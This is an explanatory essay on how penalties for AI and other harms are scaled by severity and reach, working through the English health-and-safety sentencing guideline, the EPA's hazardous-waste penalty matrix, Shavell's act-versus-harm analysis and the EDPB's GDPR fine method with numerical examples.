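# Penalties Scaled to the Severity of AI Harm: Multipliers, Impact Tiers and the Measurement of Harm

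## What a penalty is made of

A severity-weighted penalty is a sum of money that increases with how bad the harm is for each person affected (its severity) and how many people it affects (its reach). Authorities that police pollution, workplace safety, consumer products and personal data have long set penalties this way, and legislators have begun to write similar scales for artificial intelligence (AI). The final figure also depends on other quantities, and in some systems one of these affects it more than harm does.

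### Fines, compensation and punitive damages

A company that breaks a safety law and hurts someone may have to pay several times over, to different people and for different reasons.

A fine goes to the state. A regulator or a court sets it according to how serious the breach was, which need not match what any victim lost. *Negotiating EPA Penalties*, by the attorneys Thurlow and Bushey (2014), points out that fines in American environmental cases go, with few exceptions, straight into the US Treasury. They do not fund the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which demands them.

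Compensation goes to the victim and covers the loss. Civil courts usually set it. In England and Wales, judges who fine companies for unsafe workplaces follow the Sentencing Council's guideline *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015). Under that guideline, the criminal court sentencing the company should still leave compensation to the civil courts in the great majority of cases, because valuing a death or a serious injury is complex and insurance ordinarily pays.

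The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separates the two payments more strictly. Article 83 lets supervisory authorities fine a company, and Article 82 gives people a right to compensation. In a case about a compensation claim based on fear, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 20 June 2024* (2024) held that the criteria for fines do not apply to compensation. The law firm Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* summarises the court's position as being that only the fine serves to punish. According to Timelex's *Recent CJEU judgements concerning the right to compensation under Art. 82 GDPR*, this means that neither the gravity of the breach nor the company's intent can raise the award. A victim would receive the same sum for a deliberate leak as for a careless one that caused the same distress, and only the fine could reflect the difference.

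Punitive damages share features of both. They go to the claimant, as compensation does, but they go beyond the loss and serve to punish or deter. In the United States a jury may set them, subject to a judge's review. One recent case concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The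 jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, about 4.7 times the compensation.

The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they argue is the limit under Florida law. On the jury's figures, that would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the request in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). None of this money is a fine, and no regulator helped set the amount.

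### The parts of a fine

The English workplace guideline is a convenient place to see the parts, because a court works through them in a fixed order.

The court first grades culpability, or how blameworthy the company was, on four levels from a minor, isolated failing to a deliberate breach. It then grades harm from category 1 (worst) to 4, based on how bad an injury the breach risked and how likely that injury was. It may move the case to a more serious category if the breach put many people at risk or was a significant cause of actual harm. The court uses these grades and the company's turnover (its annual revenue) to find a starting amount and a range in a table. For high culpability and harm category 2, the starting amount is £1.1 million for a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, and £54,000 for one with a turnover of £2 million or less.

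From there the court raises the fine for such things as previous convictions or cutting costs at the expense of safety, and lowers it for a good record or self-reporting. It then adds any gain from the breach that it can quantify, considers the company's profit margin and means, and reduces the fine for a guilty plea.

One weakness of the tables is that their highest band begins at a turnover of £50 million, so a mid-sized manufacturer and one of the world's largest technology companies are given the same figures. The 2015 text stated that courts might need to go outside the range for a very large organisation. A 2025 amendment strengthened this, and courts now "should consider fines outside the range" for such companies, as quoted by the barrister Gray (2025) in *Health and Safety Crime Update*. There is still no precise turnover at which a company counts as very large.

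American hazardous-waste penalties have most of the same parts but combine them differently. The EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy*, named after the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, starts from a "gravity-based" amount. Staff read it from a grid that plots the potential for harm (the harm the breach could have caused, whether or not it did) against the company's departure from the rule. They add an amount for the days the breach lasted, adjust the sum for the circumstances, and then add the economic benefit of breaking the law. Under the agency's general framework, as Thurlow and Bushey describe it, case staff may raise or lower the gravity part by up to 20% on their own authority, and by more than 30% only in extraordinary circumstances. The violator's size affects the penalty much less than in England. The agency's policy for factories and other fixed sources of air pollution adds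 a sum for size, from $2,000 for the smallest violators to over $70,000 for those with more than $100 million in assets.

Stripped of local detail, a fine of this type looks like this:

*Fine = (starting amount × severity × reach × culpability × size) + profit from the breach, up to the statutory maximum*

The four factors in the middle are multipliers, which scale the starting amount up or down. Suppose a company sells an AI tool that recommends insulin doses and skips a legally required safety test. The starting amount is £100,000. A wrong dose could kill, so severity is 4. Two thousand patients use the tool, so reach is 1.5. Managers ignored a warning from their own engineers, so culpability is 2. The company is large, so size is also 2. Skipping the test saved £300,000.

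*£100,000 × 4 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 = £2,400,000*

*£2,400,000 + £300,000 = £2,700,000*

If the worst a wrong dose could do was make someone briefly unwell, severity would drop to 1 and the fine to £900,000. The £300,000 would stay the same, because it measures what the company gained. If the law capped the fine at £2 million, the company in the original example would pay £2 million, and it would pay no more for an even more dangerous tool.

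Authorities that use tables don't multiply in this way, but their tables can have similar multipliers built in. For a large company with very high culpability, the English starting amounts halve at each step, from £4 million in the worst harm category to £2 million, £1 million and then £500,000 in the mildest. On the whole, culpability affects a large company's starting amount more than harm does in these tables. Going from the mildest harm category to the worst multiplies the amount by between 8 and 30, depending on culpability, while going from low culpability to very high multiplies it by between 13 and 50, depending on harm.

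### The maximum and the ordinary fine

The statutory maximum is the highest penalty the law allows. It is usually the figure in the headline, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender pays. Fines for English workplace offences have no upper limit in law, while the guideline's range for companies runs from £50 to £10 million. Thurlow and Bushey write that EPA staff also "do not simply apply statutory maximums". At the time, the maximum under many environmental statutes was $37,500 a day, and the hazardous-waste grid went down to $150.

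The maximum is still useful as a threat. The EPA often asks for it at trial, which gives companies a reason to settle. A daily maximum can also add up to enough to endanger the whole business.

But fines can change a lot while the maximum stays the same. The average health and safety fine rose more than fivefold, from £40,500 in the ten months before the English guideline took effect in 2016 to £221,700 in a ten-month period afterwards, according to Sentencing Council figures in Shoosmiths' *Impact of sentencing guideline on regulatory fines*. The later cases may have been more serious, but the guideline could not have changed the maximum, which Parliament sets. Something similar happened in the United States after 1984, when the EPA introduced a computer model called BEN to calculate what violators had gained. The agency's civil penalty recoveries rose from $6 million to $23 million. How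 much money goes with how much harm depends on the scale below the maximum, and this is also true of AI laws, however high their maximums are.

### Penalties for acts and penalties for harm

Suppose two delivery companies of the same size break the same rule by running robots on public pavements with the emergency stop switched off. One company's robot knocks down and kills a pedestrian, while the other company's robots cause no accidents that year.

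A harm-based penalty depends on the harm that occurred, while an act-based penalty is due for the dangerous act itself. Suppose two companies use robots in the same dangerous way, and one of the robots kills someone. Only that robot's company pays a harm-based penalty, but both companies pay the same act-based penalty. The legal economist Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a regulation requires. A fine for the missing sprinklers is act-based if the hotel owes it whether or not there is a fire.

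The choice between penalizing an act and penalizing the harm it causes matters most when the offender can't pay for the worst outcome. Shavell works through a case in which an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so nobody should do it. Under a harm-based penalty, someone with assets of 400 will do it anyway, because a 10% chance of losing 400 is an expected loss of only 40. They would need assets of at least 500 to be deterred. If the state instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act, whether or not it causes harm, assets of 50 are enough.

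There are still good reasons to wait for harm before penalizing. To set the right penalty for an act, the state has to know how dangerous the act is, and the person doing it often knows this better. Shavell gives the example of a live wire left exposed. If officials have no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, an injury at least gives them evidence. Harm-based penalties also tend to be cheaper to run, since most dangerous acts harm no one and the authorities can leave those alone. Where officials know more than the company does, the argument about information favors penalizing the act itself.

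Many real systems mix the two. Under the English guideline the offence is creating the risk, so both robot companies would be guilty. If each had high culpability and had created a medium likelihood of death, both would fall in harm category 2, where the starting amount for a large company is £1.1 million. The death could then move one of them into category 1, where the starting amount is £2.4 million. In the United States, a federal appeals court left in place a $1.345 million penalty against Newell Recycling for breaking the disposal rules for PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals, even though the judges thought it severe given that there had been no actual harm.

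### Deterrence, proportionality and profit

Three aims affect the size of a penalty. Deterrence means making a breach not worth the risk, for this company and for others watching. Proportionality means that the fine should fit the seriousness of what the company did. Removal of profit means that the company should not gain from the breach. The Sentencing Council wants a single fine to achieve all three, along with punishment, and adds that "it should not be cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions."

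Authorities can read "profit" broadly. Dean Dairy, an American milk producer, put off improving its wastewater system. The delay saved it no money and raised its capital costs. The EPA still pursued more than $2 million for economic benefit, and an appeals court upheld it because the dairy had kept up its increased milk production during the delay.

The aims conflict when a breach is profitable but does little harm. Suppose a company makes £5 million by collecting location data without valid consent, and the only harm to the people concerned is some unwanted advertising. A fine in proportion to that harm might be £50,000, but removing the profit would take £5 million. The English and American methods avoid this conflict by adding the gain to the part of the penalty that reflects seriousness. The reasoning is that giving up an illegal gain only puts a company where it would have been had it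 obeyed the law.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a fine equal to the profit deters only if the regulator catches every breach. The usual remedy is to multiply the fine to account for undetected breaches, which moves the total even further from the harm. Considering the offender's ability to pay can lower the fine, although the Sentencing Council accepts that in some bad cases a fine may put the offender out of business.

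### The harms that AI can do

According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The harms those bills address have little in common except that they involve AI. The main ones for penalties are physical injury, discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud (such as using a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money), and misuse that could kill on a mass scale, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

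Some harms fit the formula better than others. A car crash produces medical records and a known number of victims. When hiring software discriminates, individual applicants may be unable to tell that it happened. There are also at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so whether there was any harm can depend on the definition used. Privacy violations may affect an enormous number of people, with a severity for each person that is nearly impossible to price. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, collected billions of images from the internet, and a lawsuit over the practice ended in a $50 million settlement, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. That is a few cents an image at most, and whether it is too little depends on the value of each person's lost privacy, which has no established price.

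Any scheme of AI penalties raises two questions. The first is how to measure harm after it has happened, when much of it is diffuse or hidden. The second is how to judge how dangerous a system is before anything has gone wrong. Mass-casualty misuse makes the second question unavoidable, because a fine based on harm would come after the deaths, and the company might not have nearly enough money to pay it.

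## Severity: the harm a breach risked and the harm it caused

Regulators outside AI have long set penalties for breaches that may not have hurt anyone. The EPA's policy on hazardous waste and the sentencing guideline on unsafe workplaces in England and Wales are both detailed enough to follow step by step. Both start from the harm a breach could have caused. They differ on what to do if the harm happens, because they disagree about whether luck should affect the penalty.

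### How the EPA judges potential for harm

The EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) Civil Penalty Policy* (2003) is still in use, with later additions on subjects such as coal ash. Staff rate a violation on its potential for harm and its extent of deviation (how much of the requirement the company failed to meet). They rate each as major, moderate or minor, which gives a grid of nine penalty ranges.

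Potential for harm depends partly on the risk that people, wildlife or the environment will be exposed to the waste. Staff first assess how likely exposure is. They look for signs such as contaminated soil or rusting drums, and check whether the site has the monitoring equipment and inspections that would catch a leak. They then assess how serious the contamination would be, based on how much waste there is, how toxic it is, whether air or groundwater could carry it, and who or what lives nearby. A wetland or a source of drinking water close to the site can move the violation up a category.

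A violation can also rank as major because it damages the regulatory programme, even if it exposes no one to waste. Examples include running a site without a permit, ignoring a formal request for information, and failing to keep a manifest, the document that travels with a shipment of waste. The EPA reasons that officials rely on these records to find dangers in time to act. Suarez (2003), then the agency's head of enforcement, told its regional offices that the 2003 revision of the policy rewrote this part to make the connection with health and the environment clearer.

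The agency could easily abuse this idea, because it calls all its requirements fundamental to the programme, and an official who took that literally could rank every missing form as major. However, the policy's own examples rate some breaches lower. If a company types a name on its manifests instead of signing them by hand, but the manifests are otherwise correct and look reliable, the potential for harm may be minor. If a company inspects its storage area twice a month when the rule requires weekly inspections, the potential for harm is moderate, because a container could leak unnoticed for up to two weeks.

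Staff need such examples because the definitions are vague. A "substantial" risk of exposure is major, a "significant" risk is moderate and a "relatively low" risk is minor, and the EPA uses the same words to grade damage to the programme. It does not attach a probability to any of these terms. Two careful officials could disagree about whether a risk is substantial or significant, and their choice can more than double the penalty. When staff prepare a complaint, the agency tells them to consider everything the violation might have led to and to resolve doubts against the violator, so far as the facts allow. They can revise their assumptions if new information comes in.

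### A badly worded financial guarantee

The EPA's example of a major potential for harm is a mistake in a legal document.

Operators of hazardous-waste facilities must show that money will be available to close them safely. They can do this by setting up a trust, but the trust agreement must use the exact wording in the regulations. An operator who uses slightly different wording breaches the regulations, even if no waste has leaked and the money has been set aside.

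A small change of wording, which the EPA accepts may look inconsequential, can alter the legal effect of the agreement, so that nobody can use the money when the facility has to close. The site could then become another abandoned waste dump. If the wording has that effect, the violation substantially damages the regulatory scheme and may also create a substantial risk of exposure, so staff rank its potential for harm as major.

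Whether a breach qualifies under this reasoning depends on what the document was supposed to do and how bad the consequences could be if it fails to do it. A spelling mistake that left the money available would not qualify.

A scale based only on injuries would score this violation at zero. It would also give a zero to an AI company that hid safety test results, if nobody had yet been harmed. The EPA's approach allows a severe penalty in such a case, but someone has to explain how the missing information could lead to harm. Without that explanation, a violation could count as "damage to the programme" when it did little more than annoy the regulator.

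### The nine-cell matrix

The extent of deviation is usually easier to judge. A facility must have a written plan for closing down. Having no plan is a major deviation, while a plan that omits one minor cleaning step is a minor one. A facility must also keep intruders out. Having no security is a major deviation, and forgetting once to lock an access route is a minor one.

These are the grid's 2003 amounts for a single violation, before the EPA adds anything for further days or for the company's economic benefit:

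| Potential for harm | Major deviation | Moderate deviation | Minor deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $22,000–$27,500 | $16,500–$21,999 | $12,100–$16,499 |
| Moderate | $8,800–$12,099 | $5,500–$8,799 | $3,300–$5,499 |
| Minor | $1,650–$3,299 | $550–$1,649 | $110–$549 |

The company that inspected its containers twice a month would fall in the middle row. It carried out roughly half the required inspections, so staff might well call the deviation moderate too, which gives a range of $5,500 to $8,799. Staff choose a figure within that range based on factors such as the company's sophistication, its cooperation and its efforts to remedy the breach.

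The midpoints of the ranges vary more with the potential for harm than with the extent of the deviation. For a major deviation, the midpoint is about $2,475 if the potential for harm is minor and $24,750 if it is major, ten times as much. When the potential for harm is major, the midpoint is about $14,300 for a minor deviation and $24,750 for a major one, only 1.7 times as much.

These ratios vary across the grid, and deviation has more effect when little harm is possible. In the bottom row, going from minor to major deviation multiplies the midpoint by about 7.5. The statutory maximum, which was $27,500 a day for each violation in 2003, may explain part of this. The top cell already reaches that maximum, so the EPA had little room to spread out the top row.

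The ranges also don't overlap between rows. The lowest penalty for a major potential for harm is $12,100, and the highest for a moderate one is $12,099. So a company that almost complied with a rule but created a major danger always starts with a higher penalty than a company that ignored a rule and created a moderate danger. The badly worded trust agreement would start with a penalty of at least $12,100 even if staff regarded the deviation as minor, which is more than the company that skipped half its inspections would face.

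Extent of deviation measures how much of the rule went unmet, regardless of whether the company meant to break it or misread it. Staff later adjust the penalty for wilfulness or negligence, the company's history and its good faith.

The dollar amounts have gone up since 2003. According to the EPA's *Enforcement Policy, Guidance & Publications*, the inflation adjustments now in effect for its penalty policies are those of January 2024 and some of those from 2013. Statutory maximums change separately. An EPA rule raised them by about 2.6% in January 2025, and they have not changed since. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) explained that the 2026 adjustment was cancelled because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price index, which the law requires for the calculation. An inflation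 adjustment that raises every cell by the same percentage does not change the ratios between cells.

### How an English court judges the harm risked

Because the English offence lies in creating a risk, the court begins by asking how serious an injury the breach risked:

- Level A covers death, a significantly shorter life, or an impairment that leaves someone dependent on others for basic needs for the rest of their life.
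- Level B covers a lesser impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on daily life or the ability to return to work, and any progressive, permanent or irreversible condition.
- Level C covers everything else.

The court then decides whether the likelihood of that injury was high, medium or low. The two answers together give the harm category.

Take a warehouse company with a turnover of £80 million, which counts as large. It uses a robot arm, and the software is supposed to stop the arm when a person comes within reach. Employees have warned that the sensors sometimes miss people in dark clothing, and managers have done nothing about it. Ignoring such concerns is one of the guideline's examples of high culpability. With that settled, the starting amounts are:

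| Likelihood | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1: £2.4 million | Category 2: £1.1 million | Category 3: £540,000 |
| Medium | Category 2: £1.1 million | Category 3: £540,000 | Category 4: £240,000 |
| Low | Category 3: £540,000 | Category 4: £240,000 | Category 4: £240,000, starting towards the bottom of the range |

The arm could kill someone, so the company is in the Level A column. If the likelihood was low, the starting amount is £540,000, and the court would normally stay within a range of £250,000 to £1.45 million. If the likelihood was high, the starting amount is £2.4 million, about 4.4 times as much, and the range is £1.5 million to £6 million.

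That difference is large in money but small compared with how much real risks vary. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year, and another has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher for the second fault, but if a court called the first likelihood low and the second high, the starting amount would be only 4.4 times higher. The fine is therefore far from proportional to expected harm. This may be sensible, since courts can rarely estimate a risk precisely and a fine a thousand times smaller would deter nobody.

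The table also assigns category 3 to some quite different risks: a low likelihood of death, a medium likelihood of a permanent injury and a high likelihood of a minor injury. Level A is the highest level, so a breach that could kill one warehouse worker starts in the same column as one that could kill thousands of people. Only the separate allowance for the number of people at risk can distinguish them.

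### Arguing about likelihood in court

The guideline does not put numbers on high, medium and low either, so the two sides can argue about likelihood. In *R v Squibb Group Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that the rational approach is for a court "to rely on the best evidence it has". Gray suggests that lawyers consider expert evidence and available statistics. For the robot arm, that might mean records of how often the sensors had missed someone, or tests with people in dark clothing. The best evidence is harder to identify for an AI system that behaves differently with every user.

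When a court sentenced the brewer Carlsberg, the choice between harm categories made a difference of over £1 million to the starting amount and over £3 million to the range of possible fines, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*. The court chose category 1 and fined the company £3 million. Those differences match the gap between categories 1 and 2 for a large company with high culpability, where the starting amounts are £2.4 million and £1.1 million.

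The tables have not changed since 2016. The amendment on very large companies took effect on 1 June 2025, according to the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines*. According to *Miscellaneous amendments*, the Council's response to the consultation, the Environment Agency had asked for clearer guidance and argued that a £5 million fine affects a company with a turnover of £200 million considerably more than one with a turnover of £4 billion. Under the amended text, courts must consider the usual harm and culpability factors for a very large company, and can't find the right fine just by applying a formula to the figures for large ones.

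This leaves it unclear how much harm should raise the fine for the companies that build the most widely used AI systems. A judge can tell that a category 1 case is worse than a category 3 case, but no table shows how much more a company with a turnover of £100 billion should pay for it. In one case the Court of Appeal held that the figures for large companies do not apply to very large ones. In another, involving the appliance maker Whirlpool, it started from those figures and adjusted them. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland asked solicitors and barristers about their experience and reported to the Council that judges differ considerably even in how they decide which companies are very large.

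### The argument that luck should not lower a penalty

So far it has made no difference whether anyone was hurt. The EPA thinks that is how it should be. Its staff are to emphasise the potential for harm over whether harm occurred, on the ground that violators "rarely have any control" over whether their pollution causes harm. They should therefore not get a lower penalty just because it didn't. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

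1. The size of a penalty should depend only on things the violator could control.
2. Once a company has broken the rules on handling waste, it can rarely control whether anyone comes to harm.
3. So whether harm occurred should rarely affect the size of the penalty.
4. So a company should not pay less simply because its violation turned out to be harmless.

The EPA states the second and fourth steps. The argument also needs the first, which is an assumption that is hard to accept without exceptions. Penalties already depend on luck in other ways. If two companies have the same rusting drums, one may pay a penalty because an inspector happened to visit, while the other is never caught. The EPA could reply that it can't remove the luck of inspection but can stop luck from changing the penalty once it has found a violation. That reply seems good enough to support a weaker version of the premise,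 that officials should keep luck out of the calculation where they can.

The second step is a factual claim, and how true it is depends on the industry. A company has little control over solvent that has already reached the groundwater, but it has more if it can find the leak early and clean it up. The EPA recognises this difference in how it treats long violations. If a company takes steps partway through that reduce the danger, staff may use a lower cell of the grid for the remaining days, but they should not do so if the contamination fades naturally.

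An AI company may have more control than a waste company at this stage, because it may be able to withdraw a faulty model or block a dangerous use within hours, at least if the model runs on its own servers. If nobody is harmed because the company acted quickly, rather than through luck, a lower penalty would be a reasonable reward. A company that has published its model for anyone to download is closer to the position of the company with solvent in the groundwater.

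The argument for ignoring the outcome is mainly about fairness. For a company with plenty of money, a certain penalty of £100,000 has the same expected cost as a one-in-ten chance of a £1 million penalty, so deterrence alone gives no reason to ignore the outcome. It does give a reason when the company couldn't pay the £1 million. But many people would still find it strange for chance to decide whether a rich company pays nothing or £1 million for the same behaviour.

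### Harm as evidence of risk

One objection is that, although luck should not count, an accident is not only luck. Dangerous sites have more accidents than safe ones, so an accident is evidence that the site was dangerous.

The robot arm example shows how strong this evidence might be. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that the faulty sensors created a 20% chance of hitting someone in a year or a 1% chance. Her estimate of the risk is the average, 10.5%. If the arm then hits someone, her estimate should rise to about 19%, because an accident is twenty times as likely at the higher level of risk. If a year passes without an accident, her estimate should fall only to about 9.5%, because most years are free of accidents even at the higher level.

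So the accident nearly doubles the estimate, while a year without one barely changes it. On these numbers, the objection supports a higher penalty for a company whose breach hurt someone, but gives very little support to a discount for a company whose breach didn't. The EPA was arguing against the discount.

The objection also weakens as the inspector learns more about the risk. If she had tested the sensors and knew that the risk was 20%, she would learn nothing new about it from the accident. The objection is strongest when officials know least about a risk in advance, as is often the case with a new AI system.

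The EPA's policy already reflects most of this point. When staff judge how probable exposure was, the first factor on their list is evidence of an actual release, such as contaminated soil or groundwater. A leak can therefore raise the penalty by showing that the waste was badly contained. The EPA thus uses the outcome to estimate the risk, without treating the harm as a separate reason to punish.

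An English court could count the same accident twice. It might decide that the likelihood of harm was high partly because the arm killed someone, then raise the fine again because there was actual harm. If the reason for the second increase is that accidents are evidence of risk, the court has already used that evidence. The Sentencing Council warns judges against double counting when they consider aggravating factors, and the same care makes sense here. An injury can also make a risk look more obvious afterwards than it was at the time.

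### The expectation that results count

The other objection doesn't depend on evidence. Suppose two warehouses use the same arm with the same fault, and everyone agrees on the risk, but the arm kills a worker in only one of them. If a judge fined both companies the same amount, the worker's family might well feel that the court had treated the death as irrelevant, and many other people would probably agree.

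The EPA's position can be partly defended on the ground that the family can claim compensation, which depends on the loss, so the death does count in the law as a whole. But a criminal sentence is also a public statement about how serious an offence was, and compensation that an insurer pays in a private settlement is a poor substitute for that. The actual harm matters to judges too, as their unease about the Newell Recycling penalty showed.

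How much weight this objection deserves is a matter of judgment. People may think less of a court that ignores a death, and a regulator needs public support. But the public may react to results partly because it assumes that the company that had the accident was more careless, which is false in this example. Even if the objection is right, it shows only that results should make some difference to the penalty. A rule that spared a company any penalty because its breach happened to cause no harm would need a much stronger argument.

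### The English compromise

Under the English guideline, the court sets the harm category according to risk, as the EPA would. If the breach was also a significant cause of actual harm, the court must consider moving up a category or substantially up within the range, but it does not have to do either. The guideline has no matching step that lowers the fine when nobody was hurt.

In the warehouse example, suppose the likelihood of a death was low. The fine then starts at £540,000, in category 3. If the arm kills someone, the court may move the case to category 2, where the fine starts at £1.1 million. For large companies with high culpability, each move up a category roughly doubles the starting amount. The accident also about doubled the inspector's estimate of the risk, though under other assumptions the increase would have been larger or smaller.

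The Sentencing Council usefully limits the increase by saying that a court should not move up a category if the actual harm was less serious than the harm risked. If the arm could have killed a worker but only bruised his shoulder, the original category already accounts for much worse harm. The rule also keeps freak accidents from having too much influence on the fine. Suppose a breach was highly likely to cause minor injuries and, through a very unusual chain of events, killed someone. Moving from category 3 to category 2 would raise the starting amount to £1.1 million, still less than half the £2.4 million for a breach that was highly likely to kill.

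The breach need only have contributed more than minimally to the harm, even if it wasn't the main cause. Jurors gave Tesla a third of the responsibility for the crash in Key Largo, and a company with that share would easily meet the test. The victim's own carelessness is unlikely to help the company, because employers must protect people who neglect their own safety in foreseeable ways. If the same rule applied to AI, a company would find it hard to blame a user for trusting a chatbot's confident medical advice.

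Someone who fully accepts the EPA's argument will still object that two companies that took the same risk can end up with starting amounts of £540,000 and £1.1 million, and that the difference may be entirely due to chance. Describing the rule as an increase for the unlucky company instead of a discount for the lucky one doesn't do much to answer this objection, since the lucky one pays less either way. But the rule does set a high minimum. The lucky company still starts at £540,000, whereas it would pay nothing under a purely harm-based penalty.

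The increase is also proportionally largest for the companies least to blame for the accident, although the sums are smaller. For a large company, moving up a category doubles the starting amount if culpability is very high, but roughly triples it if culpability is low, for example from £100,000 to £300,000. This might be justified if actual harm is supposed to be evidence that a company was running a larger risk than it seemed. But if the aim is to keep luck from deciding the penalty, the Council should have made the proportional increase smallest for the least culpable companies.

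## Reach: counting the people, products and days affected

An English court may raise a workplace fine if the breach put many people at risk, but the Sentencing Council does not specify how many. Regulators of personal data, consumer products and oil spills have needed clearer methods, because one breach can involve millions of people, products or barrels of oil. They disagree about what to count and whether the fine should keep rising with the count.

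### The five steps of a European data-protection fine

The GDPR sets only maximum fines. For breaches such as poor security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For more basic breaches, such as using personal data without a legal basis, it is €20 million or 4%. National authorities choose a figure below these limits, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, has given them a common method. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) divide the work into five steps:

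1. The authority decides how many separate breaches there were. If several arise from the same or linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious one. Unconnected breaches each get their own fine and their own maximum.
2. It finds a starting amount from the type of breach, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
3. It raises or lowers that amount for the company's behaviour, such as earlier breaches, profit from this one or quick action to limit the damage.
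4. It checks that the fine is within the legal maximum.
5. It asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it again if not. It may add a multiplier for deterrence or, in exceptional cases, reduce the fine for a company that can't pay.

The first step involves counting separate failures. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company has a badly secured website, hasn't told its employees how it uses their data, and hasn't reported a leak of data about its suppliers. These failures are unrelated, so the company receives three fines, with no joint maximum.

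Reach mostly enters at the second step, when the authority rates the breach as low, medium or high in seriousness:

| Seriousness | Share of the legal maximum | Starting amount if the maximum is €20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | Up to €2 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | €2 million to €4 million |
| High | 20–100% | €4 million to €20 million |

The authority sets the rating without a formula. It considers how many people the breach affected or could have affected, how much of the country or continent it covered, and how long it lasted. It also considers the damage to each person, how sensitive the data was, how much data there was about each person, and whether the company acted intentionally. It may compare the number affected with the total number of customers or citizens, because a high proportion suggests a fault in the whole system.

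A breach that causes mild harm can still be rated high if it affects many people. The EDPB describes a telephone company that passed on its customers' names and numbers for marketing. All 4 million customers, in a country of 14 million people, received unwanted calls. The calls were only a nuisance, but the EDPB rates the breach as high, partly because of its reach and partly because the company had carried on for years against the advice of its own data protection officer. By contrast, it gives a low rating to an online shop that answered about 50 of 1,000 requests for personal data up to three months late.

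The bands limit how much reach can raise the starting amount. If everything else about a breach points to a medium rating, affecting ten million people instead of ten thousand can at most double that amount, unless it moves the breach into another band. Within the high band, reach can make up to a fivefold difference.

The authority may then reduce the starting amount to suit a smaller company:

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount |
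|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3–2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5–10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8–20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15–50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40–100% |
| Over €500 million | No reduction |

Companies above €500 million get no reduction because their legal maximum is already a percentage of turnover. Adjacent ranges overlap, so a company that grows from €49 million to €51 million need not face a sudden jump.

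### Sixteen patients or 95,000

One of the EDPB's examples shows how much the actual and potential reach of a breach can differ. A hospital had strict rules on which staff could open which patient files, but it didn't remove old permissions when someone moved to another department. At least 150 of its 3,500 staff had the wrong permissions, which exposed at least 20,000 of its 95,000 patient files. The hospital could show that staff had used these permissions to look at files at least 16 times.

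The actual reach is therefore 16. The potential reach is 20,000 if the authority counts the files that the wrong people could open, and 95,000 if it counts every patient, since the fault was systemic and could have exposed anyone's file. The authority in the example considers all three numbers and rates the breach as medium, because the files held health data and many patients could have been affected, although few were. The legal maximum here for a security breach is €10 million, so the starting amount would be between €1 million and €2 million before any reduction for size.

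The figure of 16 is uncertain because the EDPB treats 16 instances as 16 people, and one nurse may have opened the same file three times. It is also a minimum that depends on what the hospital could show. A hospital that kept no record of who opened which files could have shown nothing, and a method based only on actual reach would reward it for that.

Potential reach can overstate the danger, because almost any security fault could in principle expose everyone in the database. In this case the people with access were hospital employees, most of whom had no reason to look. If the same 20,000 files had been open to anyone on the internet, the potential reach would have been the same but the danger far greater. Regulators therefore need to weight potential reach by the likelihood that someone would be affected, as an English court weighs the likelihood of an injury. The EDPB's method allows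 this but doesn't require it.

### The same breach at two companies

Suppose two companies each run a transcription app with a million customers, and both use their customers' recordings to train speech models without a legal basis. One company has a turnover of €10 billion and the other €30 million. The authority rates both breaches as medium and chooses the middle of the band. It then adds 30% because both companies have been fined for something similar before.

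| | €10 billion company | €30 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | €400 million | €20 million |
| Medium band | €40 million to €80 million | €2 million to €4 million |
| Middle of the band | €60 million | €3 million |
| After adjusting for size | €60 million | €150,000 (5%) |
| After adding 30% | €78 million | €195,000 |

Both fines are well below the legal maximum. The 30% matches the increase in the EDPB's example of a sports club that used facial recognition two years after a fine for using fingerprints, although the Board warns authorities not to treat its percentages as precedents. The 5% is also a choice, since an authority could pick anything from 1.5% to 10% for a company of this size, which would put the smaller fine between €58,500 and €390,000.

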